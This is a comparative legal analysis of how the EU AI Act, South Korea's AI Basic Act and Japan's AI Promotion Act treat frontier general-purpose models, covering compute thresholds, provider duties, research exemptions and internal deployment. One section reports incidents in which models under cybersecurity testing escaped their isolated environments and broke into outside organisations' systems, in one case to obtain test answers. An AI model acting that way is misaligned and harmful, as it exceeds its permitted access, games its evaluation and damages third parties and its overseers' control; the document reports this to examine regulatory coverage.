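# How the EU, South Korea and Japan regulate frontier general-purpose AI models

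## The three laws and the bodies that apply them

The European Union, South Korea and Japan each have a general law on artificial intelligence. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and Japan's AI Promotion Act has applied in full since September 2025. Most of what these laws contain concerns recruitment software, medical devices, labels on deepfakes, research policy and support for industry. Only a small part of each law relates to frontier models, the few that companies train at the edge of what is technically possible. The EU places binding duties on the companies that make these models, South Korea imposes safety duties for a few very large AI systems, and Japan relies on voluntary guidance.

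### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. "General-purpose" means one model can do many different tasks, such as writing software, summarising a contract and answering questions about chemistry. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. "Frontier model" has no legal meaning in the EU, where the statutory term is "general-purpose AI model", or GPAI model. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a GPAI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products.

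Governments single out the most capable general-purpose models for two reasons. Thousands of products may run on the same model, so a flaw in it spreads to all of them. A model good enough to help a working biologist or security engineer may also help someone who wants to cause harm. The EU's definition of "systemic risk" covers both concerns. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities" and able to spread at scale to everyone who builds on the model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve.

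A regulator still needs a way to identify these models, preferably before anything goes wrong. The EU and Korea both start from training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored as a string of digits and an exponent. Training uses enormous numbers of these steps to adjust the model's internal values.

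Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, not the speed of the computers. If a developer ran 10,000 chips that each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, together they would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ a second. After about 29 days they would pass 10²⁵ operations, the level above which EU law presumes systemic risk. They would need roughly 290 days to reach 10²⁶, where Korea's duties begin. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a paper for the Stimson Center in Washington, mistakenly defines the Korean figure as a rate per second. The law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) correctly gives it as cumulative compute.

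*Recital 111* of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory preamble, counts all computation intended to improve the model before deployment toward the total. That includes pre-training (the long first phase on very large amounts of data), fine-tuning (later training for particular behaviour) and the generation of synthetic data (training material that another model writes).

The case for using compute as a measure is mostly practical. A developer can estimate training compute from its hardware and schedule before training starts, whereas a capability test requires a model to test. The recital calls compute only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and acknowledges that a model's full abilities may be understood only after its release. However, as algorithms improve, models need less compute to reach the same ability, so a fixed threshold gradually stops marking the frontier.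 The recital therefore provides for adjusting the threshold over time, supplementing it with benchmarks, and allowing the Commission to designate individual models that fall below it.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. As an EU regulation, it applies directly in every member state without national legislation. Most of it is a kind of product-safety law for AI systems, the products and services that companies build on models. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* sorts these systems into four levels of risk. The Act bans practices such as social scoring, classifies uses such as CV-sorting software as high-risk, and places few or no rules on most other systems.

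The rules for GPAI models are separate from those four levels and apply to the model itself. Every provider of a GPAI model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of GPAI models with systemic risk must also assess and mitigate that risk. In its guidelines on these rules, the European Commission (2025) describes systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models.

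Those guidelines, published on 18 July 2025, are one of two texts that add detail to the regulation. They cover, among other things, who counts as a provider and which models count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) makes clear that they are not legally binding, but they set out how the Commission will interpret the Act when enforcing it. The other text is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts delivered on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter sets out a way to meet the systemic-risk duties in far more detail than the Act does.

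The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises the providers of GPAI models. Under Article 3, any reference in the Act to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission. National authorities police most other AI products but do not supervise GPAI models. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began in August 2026. The Office had also just appointed a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, whose duties include model testing.

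In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to simplify it. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postpones the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. It does not change Articles 51 to 55, which classify GPAI models and set their providers' main duties. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* likewise concludes that the amendment neither suspends nor defers the obligations on GPAI models.

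Two changes marginally affect frontier developers. The Commission lost its power to approve a GPAI code of practice by implementing act, a binding measure that could have given the Code general validity across the EU. The legislators reasoned that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, meaning that providers who follow a code are not legally presumed to have complied with the law. The Commission must still publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate, and providers may rely on a code it finds adequate.

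The other change gave the AI Office exclusive charge of most AI systems whose maker also trained the underlying model, including when two companies in the same group split the work. Since frontier developers usually sell their own chatbots and agents, the Office will often supervise both the model and the product. The amendment also provides for "adequate resources" for the Office, but it gives no figure and makes the funding subject to the ordinary budget procedure.

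### South Korea's AI Basic Act

The Korean law has two English names. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, titles its translation *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), following the official Korean convention of translating *gibonbeop* as "framework act". The translator notes that "Basic Act", the name in common use, is more literal. The National Assembly passed the law in December 2024, the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

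Lee reports that Korean lawmakers say 80 to 90 per cent of the Act is devoted to promoting industry. The list of articles makes that plausible. As amended in January 2026, the Act has seventeen articles in its chapter on technology and industry, on subjects from start-ups to data centres, and one article, Article 32, on the safety duty that applies to frontier AI (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026).

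The regulatory part covers three areas, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) in the Korea Herald. The first is high-impact AI, meaning systems in sensitive fields such as energy supply, health care and loan assessment. The second is generative AI, which is subject to transparency duties, chiefly labelling. The third is high-performance AI, the Korean counterpart to the EU's upper tier. Korean officials presented the safety duties for high-performance AI as a world first. They were the first imposed by a country, but the EU's duties for GPAI models with systemic risk had applied since the previous August.

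Korea spreads its rules over more layers than the EU does:

- The **Act** lays down the duty.
- The **Enforcement Decree**, a presidential decree, supplies what the Act leaves open, including the compute figure. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* dates the signature to 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect.
- A **notice** from the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) is to set out how a developer performs the safety duty.
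- MSIT's **guidelines** explain the rules to companies. One of the set deals with the safety of advanced AI.

The notice was still a draft on 24 August 2026, seven months after the duty took effect, when BSA, a software industry association, commented on it in *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026). BSA wanted the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) to hold the notice back until work on revising the Act was complete. MSIT already lists two amending laws, dated 1 October 2025 and 20 January 2026. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a law firm note, describes the January amendment, which covers matters such as support for specialists and the use of AI in the public sector. The amendment's remaining parts were due to take effect on 21 July 2026.

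MSIT administers the Act. It writes the notices and guidelines, investigates, and can order corrections and impose fines. The US government's International Trade Administration describes a "minimum regulation" approach, with a grace period of at least one year in which MSIT generally defers investigations and fines. The exceptions are cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or human-rights violations. The Korea AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI) researches and analyses safety risks. It opened in November 2024, before the Act passed, and Article 12 now provides for it.

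### Japan's AI Promotion Act

On 28 May 2025 Japan's parliament approved the AI Promotion Act, whose full title covers both research into AI-related technologies and their use. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, classes it as a "fundamental law" (*kihonhō*), the same word as the Korean *gibonbeop*. Despite the shared label, Korea's framework act imposes duties backed by fines, while Japan's act sets principles and organises the government's own work.

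The purpose of Japan's Act was economic. Private investment in AI in Japan lagged far behind that in the United States, China and Britain, and the government had said it wanted to make Japan the world's "most AI-friendly country". The Act does not classify AI by risk and has no separate tier for the most capable models. Businesses must "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures, which in Japanese legislation means a duty to make reasonable efforts, without legal sanction. The Act contains no penalties.

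Japan's Act leaves the detail to other documents. It requires the government to draw up a Basic Plan setting out the national AI strategy, and Article 13 provides for a guideline on the proper development and use of AI. The government issued that guideline on 19 December 2025 to encourage "voluntary and active efforts" by everyone involved with AI, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). Older guidance also remains in place, including the AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries issued in April 2024. Developers of the most advanced systems also have a voluntary international code of conduct, which the G7 agreed in 2023 under Japan's presidency as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. The factsheet describes Japan's approach as mainly soft law, though it adds that the government is still considering whether regulation is needed.

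The AI Strategic Headquarters directs this policy. The Prime Minister chairs it and every cabinet minister belongs to it, so it has political weight that the AI Office and MSIT lack, but it coordinates ministries and does not regulate companies. Ten ministries and five government-affiliated organisations set up the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in February 2024. It supports the government on AI safety and has published guides to safety evaluation and to red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it.

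### How the rules change, and when they took effect

The three governments put their detailed rules at different legal levels, which also affects how easily they can revise them. The Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold by delegated act, but either the European Parliament or the Council can block the change by objecting within three months. Korea's threshold is set by a presidential decree, which the government can revise without a vote in the National Assembly. In Japan, the Headquarters adopted the December 2025 guideline by its own decision. Simpler procedures help rules keep up with a fast-moving technology, but they also make it easier to loosen a rule when industry complains.

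In both the EU and Korea, the duties took effect before the authorities were ready to punish breaches. In the EU this gap lasted a year, until the Commission's enforcement powers over GPAI providers began on 2 August 2026. In Korea it will last until late January 2027 at the earliest.

| Date | Jurisdiction | What took effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | EU | AI Act enters into force, with most duties to follow in stages |
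| 4 June 2025 | Japan | AI Promotion Act partly in force |
| 2 August 2025 | EU | Duties begin for providers of GPAI models |
| 1 September 2025 | Japan | Act fully in force; AI Strategic Headquarters established |
| 19 December 2025 | Japan | Guideline under Article 13 adopted |
| 22 January 2026 | South Korea | AI Basic Act and Enforcement Decree in force; grace period of at least a year for investigations and fines |
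| 27 July 2026 | EU | Omnibus amendment in force; main GPAI duties unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Commission's enforcement powers over GPAI providers begin |
| 2 August 2027 | EU | Deadline for GPAI models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

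## What is regulated: models, systems and unreleased models

The EU's systemic-risk duties apply to models, while Korea's safety duties apply to AI systems. Japan's act covers AI-related technology in general and has no rule specific to models or systems. The difference matters when several companies stand between the developer and the final user, because it can be unclear which of them owes the duty. It matters even more when a developer does not release its model.

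### The definitions

Roughly, a model is a trained network, made up of a very large set of numerical values and the code to run it. A system is what a company builds around the model, including an interface, standing instructions, tools and permission to use them. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around GPT models.

The EU AI Act defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model". Under Recital 97, models are essential components of AI systems but become systems only with further parts, such as a user interface. As a working test, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if the developer used more than 10²³ FLOP to train it and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

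Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that "can influence physical or virtual environments". Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that this definition does not depend on who uses the system. A tool that only the developer's own staff can open is therefore still an AI system. Pistillo also links the legal distinction between a model and a system to a practical one, since a model can do much more, good or bad, once a company gives it access to code, computing power and other resources, which usually means building it into a system.

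Article 3(3) defines a "provider" as anyone who develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under their own name, whether for money or for free. A provider's obligations depend on whether its product is a system or a model, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* explains. The systemic-risk duties apply to the model's provider, while most of the Act's other duties apply to a system's provider or to the "deployer" who uses the system.

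Korea's AI Basic Act defines an AI system much as the EU does, but it has no separate category for models. It places duties on "AI business operators", which are either AI developers, who develop AI and provide it to others, or AI-using business operators, who offer products or services using AI that a developer has provided. A person who only receives the product is a "user" and has no duties. Article 32, the frontier safety duty, applies to AI business operators for AI systems whose cumulative training compute passes the threshold. Since companies train models rather than systems, in practice a system must take its compute figure from the model inside it.

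Japan's AI Promotion Act defines AI-related technology as the technology needed to artificially reproduce human abilities such as cognition, inference and judgement, together with the information-processing systems that use it. This definition covers both models and systems. The Act applies to businesses that develop or provide products or services using the technology, and to those that use it in their work. The voluntary AI Guidelines for Business are more specific and divide companies into developers, providers and business users.

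### Who carries the duty when several companies are involved

Suppose an American developer sells access to one very large model, and 500 companies build products on it, such as a tutoring app, a legal search tool and a customer-service bot. In the EU, the developer must meet the systemic-risk duties once for the model, however many products use it. The 500 companies are providers of AI systems, and any duties they have depend on what their products are used for. If the developer also sells its own chatbot, it has both sets of duties, according to the trade news site PPC Land's account of the Commission's guidelines.

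The guidelines make one exception, which lets a developer avoid the model duties by explicitly excluding the EU from the model's distribution. If another company still builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company legally becomes the model's provider. This ensures that someone has the duties, but it may be a company that knows little about how the developer trained the model.

The same example is less clear under Korean law. Read literally, Article 32 covers all 500 products, because each is an AI system above the compute threshold and the article applies to AI business operators without distinguishing developers from companies that build on their work. It would make little sense to ask a tutoring company to identify risks that arose in pre-training, so the natural reading places the main duty on the developer, as in the EU. In the EU this follows from the definitions, but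 in Korea it depends on how MSIT's notice and guidelines divide the duties.

In the EU, a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numerical values that training produced) for anyone to download and run is the model's provider, because publishing them counts as placing the model on the market. The Commission's examples of placing on the market include uploading a model to a public repository and offering it through an API (an interface for other companies' software) or a chatbot, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). The Act's relief for open-source models does not extend to those with systemic risk. A company that downloads the weights and builds a product has only the duties that apply to AI systems. If it retrains the model substantially, it can become a provider too, but its duties are limited to the modification, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope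 of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

After publishing a model's weights, the developer cannot see what people do with them or get them back, yet it must still assess and mitigate systemic risks. The person who actually controls a given copy may have no such duty. Korea's text is a little wider. Whoever publishes the weights has developed AI and, on an ordinary reading, provided it. A company that runs the downloaded model as a service is an AI-using business operator, so the wording of Article 32 covers it even if it did not change the model.

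An agent is a system that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a payment account. When a start-up builds an agent on someone else's frontier model in the EU, the model's developer has the systemic-risk duties and the start-up is the provider of an AI system. The AI Office supervises the model, but a national authority will normally supervise the agent if the start-up is independent of the model's developer.

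This division does not fit agents very well. Much of what makes an agent dangerous may come from the start-up's choices, such as which tools it connects, how long the agent runs unattended and whether a person approves its actions. The model's developer must assess the model's risks and can anticipate that customers will build agents, but it does not design those agents. Korea's focus on systems has an advantage here, because Korea regulates the agent itself and the start-up is an AI business operator. But a start-up without access to the model's training or weights could perform only part of the duty.

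### Placing on the market, and the research exemptions

The EU Act applies to GPAI models when a provider places them on the market, which Article 3(9) defines as making them available on the Union market for the first time. Article 3(10) defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free of charge.

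Developers must still consider the Act before they release a model. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that, according to the Commission, the duties to assess and mitigate a model's systemic risks run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Companies that sign the Code of Practice likewise agree to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The law firm Orrick notes that a developer may also have to notify the Commission of a model before it finishes training it, but adds that the guidelines left the duties during development largely unexplained.

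All of this concerns a model that the company eventually releases. Pistillo separates this from the harder question of whether the Act applies to a model that the company uses only internally. Because such a model is never released, the duties can't apply to it on the basis of a later release. The developer's internal use would have to bring the model under the Act by itself.

Two research exemptions in Article 2 limit what the EU AI Act covers. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which someone "specifically developed" them and put them into service. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) therefore concerns AI used as a research tool, while Article 2(8) concerns research on the AI itself.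 Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions.

That limit is narrower than it sounds. Article 3(57) defines testing in real-world conditions as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The definition was written for trials such as a hospital testing a diagnostic tool on patients, not for a model that leaves a test environment without permission. Elsewhere, the Act regulates such trials for high-risk systems, and the European Union's July 2026 amendment extended those rules to more high-risk products.

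### Whether internal deployment counts

Internal deployment matters for safety because developers generally have their best models before the public does. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. One obvious use for an unreleased model is to help develop the next one. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) add that companies may run internal models with fewer safeguards, especially when testing their full capabilities. They expect the gap between internal and public models to widen as AI does more of the research.

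The AI Act does not mention internal deployment. Pistillo identifies four phrases in Article 2(1) that could nevertheless cover it.

| Phrase in Article 2(1) | How it could cover internal use | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Providers "putting into service" AI systems | The definition includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union" | It is unclear what "in the Union" requires of a company that runs its systems elsewhere |
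| Providers "placing on the market" AI systems | A "commercial activity" can include use in the supplier's own business | This strains the ordinary meaning of "market" and leaves little difference from putting into service |
| Deployers located in the Union | Employees in an EU office use an internal tool, wherever the company built it | It depends on the company having users in the EU |
| Output "used in the Union" | A system runs in the United States and EU colleagues use its research results | It depends on the results reaching the EU |

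The definition of putting into service gives the strongest support, because it expressly includes a provider's own use. A serious objection is that these arguments are mainly about systems, while the systemic-risk duties apply to models. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers who place systems on the market or put them into service, but it covers providers of GPAI models only when they place those models on the market. The definition of a GPAI model also supports this objection, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release.

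Pistillo's answer relies on another part of Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market when a provider builds its own model into its own system and then puts that system into service. Suppose a developer builds an unreleased model into a coding agent, and engineers in its Dublin office start using the agent. Pistillo argues that the developer has then put a system into service for its own use in the Union, so the recital deems the model to be on the market and the systemic-risk duties apply. Pistillo considers this more persuasive than stretching the word "market", and notes that a model without a system around it is of little use inside the company, as it is outside.

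The argument is good, but it rests heavily on a recital. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, not to override them, and a judge might think the drafters deliberately left "putting into service" out of the rule for models. Recital 97 also partly supports the other side. Under it, the model duties do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines, however, list some internal processes among their examples of placing on the market.

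Together, these texts suggest that whether the Act covers a model used internally depends on what it is used for. A model that sorts the developer's expenses is probably outside the Act. A model that writes code for the developer's next commercial model seems hard to describe as inessential to the developer's products. On this reading, the Act would cover the internal uses that worry safety researchers most, although no court has ruled on the question.

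Pistillo also argues that if the Act covered internal systems but not internal GPAI models, it would cover a company's weaker, specialised tools and miss its most capable ones. A defender of the narrow reading could reply that this was deliberate, since lawyers have described the model rules as a lighter version of the rules for systems, and a legislature may prefer to regulate only what reaches the public.

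Even a model that passes this test might fall under the exemption for scientific research in Article 2(6). The Act does not define "scientific", so it is unclear whether automated AI research qualifies. The Act distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and under Recital 25 other AI systems remain covered even if researchers use them. Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, for guidance because it makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research uses less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, while product-oriented research can extend to full-scale production.

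By analogy, whether work counts as scientific or product-oriented would depend on its scale and purpose. Training a small model to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour would be scientific. Work on making training more efficient would be product-oriented. Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison has weaknesses. Scale is an unreliable test because the Large Hadron Collider is plainly science despite being large, and EU data-protection law counts applied and privately funded research as scientific regardless of size. Purpose is also unreliable, since a general discovery about learning may become the basis of a later product.

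The words "specifically" and "sole" probably matter more than the chemicals analogy. A general-purpose model has many uses, and a company that trains one at frontier scale usually means to use what it learns commercially. Such a company would have trouble showing that science was its only purpose. However, Article 2(6) exempts systems *or* models, so a company might build a research-only system around a general model and argue that at least the system is exempt.

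Article 2(8) is less of an obstacle to covering internal deployment, because it covers the period before any deployment. On Pistillo's reading, a developer may experiment, train and test outside the Act, which begins to apply when the company deploys the result, internally or externally. Under this reading, the Act treats an evaluation differently from an internal coding agent, even if the same model runs in both.

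### Unreleased models in Korea and Japan

Korea's Act has no counterpart to the EU's research exemptions. Article 4 excludes only uses that are solely for national defence or security. The duty in Article 32 does not depend on the system being placed on a market, and it covers risks throughout the AI lifecycle. At first sight, Korea's Act therefore reaches unreleased models more easily than the EU Act does.

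The Act defines an AI developer as someone who develops AI *and provides it*, so a laboratory that never supplied AI to anyone would not be an AI business operator. OpenAI and Google do provide AI and are business operators, but it is unclear whether Article 32 covers every system they have above the threshold or only those they provide. The text allows the wider reading, but a company would surely argue that a duty on "business operators" concerns their business with others. Territory may also limit the Act's reach, because it covers conduct abroad only if that conduct affects the Korean market or users in Korea, and an unreleased model running in California may affect neither.

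Japan's AI Promotion Act covers research and development as well as use, so it applies whether or not a model reaches the market. The G7 code of conduct likewise asks developers of advanced systems to identify and reduce risks during development, before deployment. Japanese policy therefore covers a model from the start of development, even if the company keeps it in-house, but the company has no enforceable safety duty for it.

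### The Hugging Face breach and the Anthropic incidents

An incident in July 2026 raised these questions in practice. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the break-in.

OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. It had relaxed their usual safeguards for the test and placed them in an isolated environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. The models reached the internet anyway and broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure to get the answers to the test. They also compromised some of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. As far as anyone outside the company knows, no person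 told them to do this.

Two facts about the incident matter for the legal question. First, OpenAI's later report attributed it mainly to a research prototype. The company's first announcement had named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later, it clarified that the pre-release model was this prototype, which was "never intended for public release" and had since been deactivated. Second, OpenAI had some warning. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models in testing reach the internet in late May, and that staff who received another alert on 27 June decided to let the evaluation continue.

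After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). On 30 July it reported three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet during cybersecurity evaluations and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations (Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026)). Anthropic's cases involved an outside company's test environment, so more than one party could be said to have been running the test. In September Google reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, which it had treated as within the test's scope.

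### Did the AI Act apply?

The Commission has not taken a firm position on whether using a model internally counts as placing it on the market. It told MLex (2026) that internal use, including testing like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, "might constitute market placement", and that it would assess each incident separately. By October it was investigating both companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

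Lawyers disagree about the answer. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the view that the research exemption puts testing out of the Act's reach. The Next Web likewise attributes the gap to the fact that the model chiefly responsible was never on the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), by contrast, argues that companies cannot assume an in-house model is out of scope. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel whom Soares interviewed, sees no clear consensus. He calls the Act "product legislation" and thinks its concepts leave real doubt about models that interacted with real systems without ever formally entering a market.

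The simplest argument for applying the Act relies on GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI described only the other model as pre-release. If Sol was on the EU market at the time, OpenAI already owed systemic-risk duties for it, and in the Commission's view those duties last for the model's whole life, including while its provider tests it. OpenAI might object that a test version with relaxed safeguards was not the product it had released, but it would be odd if a provider could avoid the Act by switching off safeguards. The argument's weakness is that it depends on Sol happening to be involved, since there would have been no released model for the duties to cover if the pre-release model had acted alone.

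How the rules apply to the prototype depends largely on what else OpenAI was doing with it. If staff in the EU already used it for everyday coding or research, Pistillo's argument about internal systems could apply. If OpenAI only ever tested it, the company has a strong case for exemption under Article 2(8), since an evaluation is a form of testing. The case for the scientific research exemption looks weaker, because Pistillo has in mind small controlled experiments, while the prototype is about the same scale as Sol and was built by a company that sells models.

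Another argument is that the exemption ended when the models got out. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent begins operating in the real world. This is a plausible reading of the purpose of Article 2(8). The law can exempt laboratory work because failures there stay in the laboratory, so the exemption makes no sense once they do not. The wording supports this reading less well. Under the Act, real-world testing is something a company sets out to do, for the system's intended purpose, whereas OpenAI meant to keep the models contained.

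Uuk's reading also has a timing problem. Most of the systemic-risk duties, which include assessing the model, securing it and reducing the risk, have to be carried out in advance. If they began only when a model escaped, the developer would immediately be in breach of duties it had not owed before the escape. A careful company would therefore comply from the start of testing. That may be a good outcome, but starting the duties at escape would be a strange way for a law to require it.

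Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the Commission's case-by-case approach was "not enough for legal certainty". Lagodinsky wants the Commission to explain how it reads the exemption, and thinks the Act would need updating if a broad reading is correct. In Lagodinsky's view, the risk arises as soon as the technology exists, even before a company offers it to the public. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, goes further and considers the Act inadequate for frontier models, given recent advances in their cyber capabilities.

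A Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU already has "everything in place". Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the legal powers exist, but told Soares that the AI Office lacks the political backing, resources and expertise to use them. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested that regulators should spell out which safety measures they can demand, perhaps including a ban on internet access until a developer has fixed the problem.

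More staff would not settle whether the EU Act covers a model that is never released, though Benifei may be right about resources. Explicit wording could settle it quite easily. California's SB 53, which Pistillo cites for contrast, expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. The EU Act has no such express requirement.

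## When a model comes under the frontier rules

In the EU, a general-purpose model comes under the frontier rules if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider can contest this presumption, and the Commission can apply the rules to models below that threshold. South Korea sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and a system must also meet two other criteria. Japanese law sets no threshold.

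### Calculating training compute

A common formula for estimating training compute is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. To process one token, a model performs roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

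Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so N should be the number of active parameters. For a model with 400 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is well above the EU threshold and about a third of Korea's. One trillion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens give 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which exceeds both.

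| Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | At or above Korea's 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes, but two other criteria remain |

The two thresholds are therefore not equivalent, and both measure the total number of operations used in training, not operations per second. Min's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* correctly puts the Korean figure at ten times the European one but gives it as operations "per second". ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* makes the same mistake, probably because "FLOPs", the plural, looks like "FLOPS", the usual abbreviation for the rate. If 10²⁶ were a rate, a developer would need about 250 billion chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴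 operations a second, to reach it, so the law would cover nobody.

The formula covers one training run, but the total that counts legally can be larger. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let providers estimate compute either from the model's design, as above, or from the number of chips, their speed and their running time. The estimate should be accurate to within 30 per cent in the provider's best judgement. A model that its provider estimates at 9 × 10²⁴ could therefore be above the threshold.

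The guidelines also treat anything the provider does to a model after its main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so releasing an updated version does not restart the count of training compute. Evaluations that only measure a model should not count, since Recital 111 covers computation meant to improve the model.

Korea's rules for counting training computation are less settled. The draft guidelines of September 2025 offered three methods, based on theory, statistics or hardware logs, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. The draft notice of August 2026 counts "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning", but lets a developer leave out computation that made no "substantial contribution" to the AI's capabilities. The English version of BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice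 to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) objects that the draft does not define that phrase. The objection is fair, because a developer that abandons a training run halfway and starts again could plausibly count the first attempt or omit it, and near the threshold that choice could decide whether the law applies.

### The EU's presumption, notification and rebuttal

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. A model whose training compute exceeds the threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

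Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the high-impact condition or learning that it will meet it. The deadline can fall well before the model is finished, because a developer has to reserve chips in advance and so knows roughly how much compute it will use. At the speed given above, a cluster of 10,000 chips would take about 104 days to train the 400-billion-parameter model. A developer that settled the plan before starting would have to notify the Commission about three months before training finished. The Commission likewise expects notification when providers "know they are developing one of the most advanced models".

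Read strictly, the duty to notify applies to any model with high-impact capabilities, regardless of training compute. A provider whose model was trained with 8 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations but matched the best in the world would have to notify too. In practice, few companies below the compute threshold are likely to notify on the basis of their own benchmark scores when no legal presumption applies to their model. Above the threshold, the notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, and the Commission may designate a model if it discovers that the provider failed to notify.

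A provider can use its notification to argue that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The provider has to make the case, and if its argument fails, the model remains in the upper tier. Article 52 does not suspend the provider's duties while the Commission decides.

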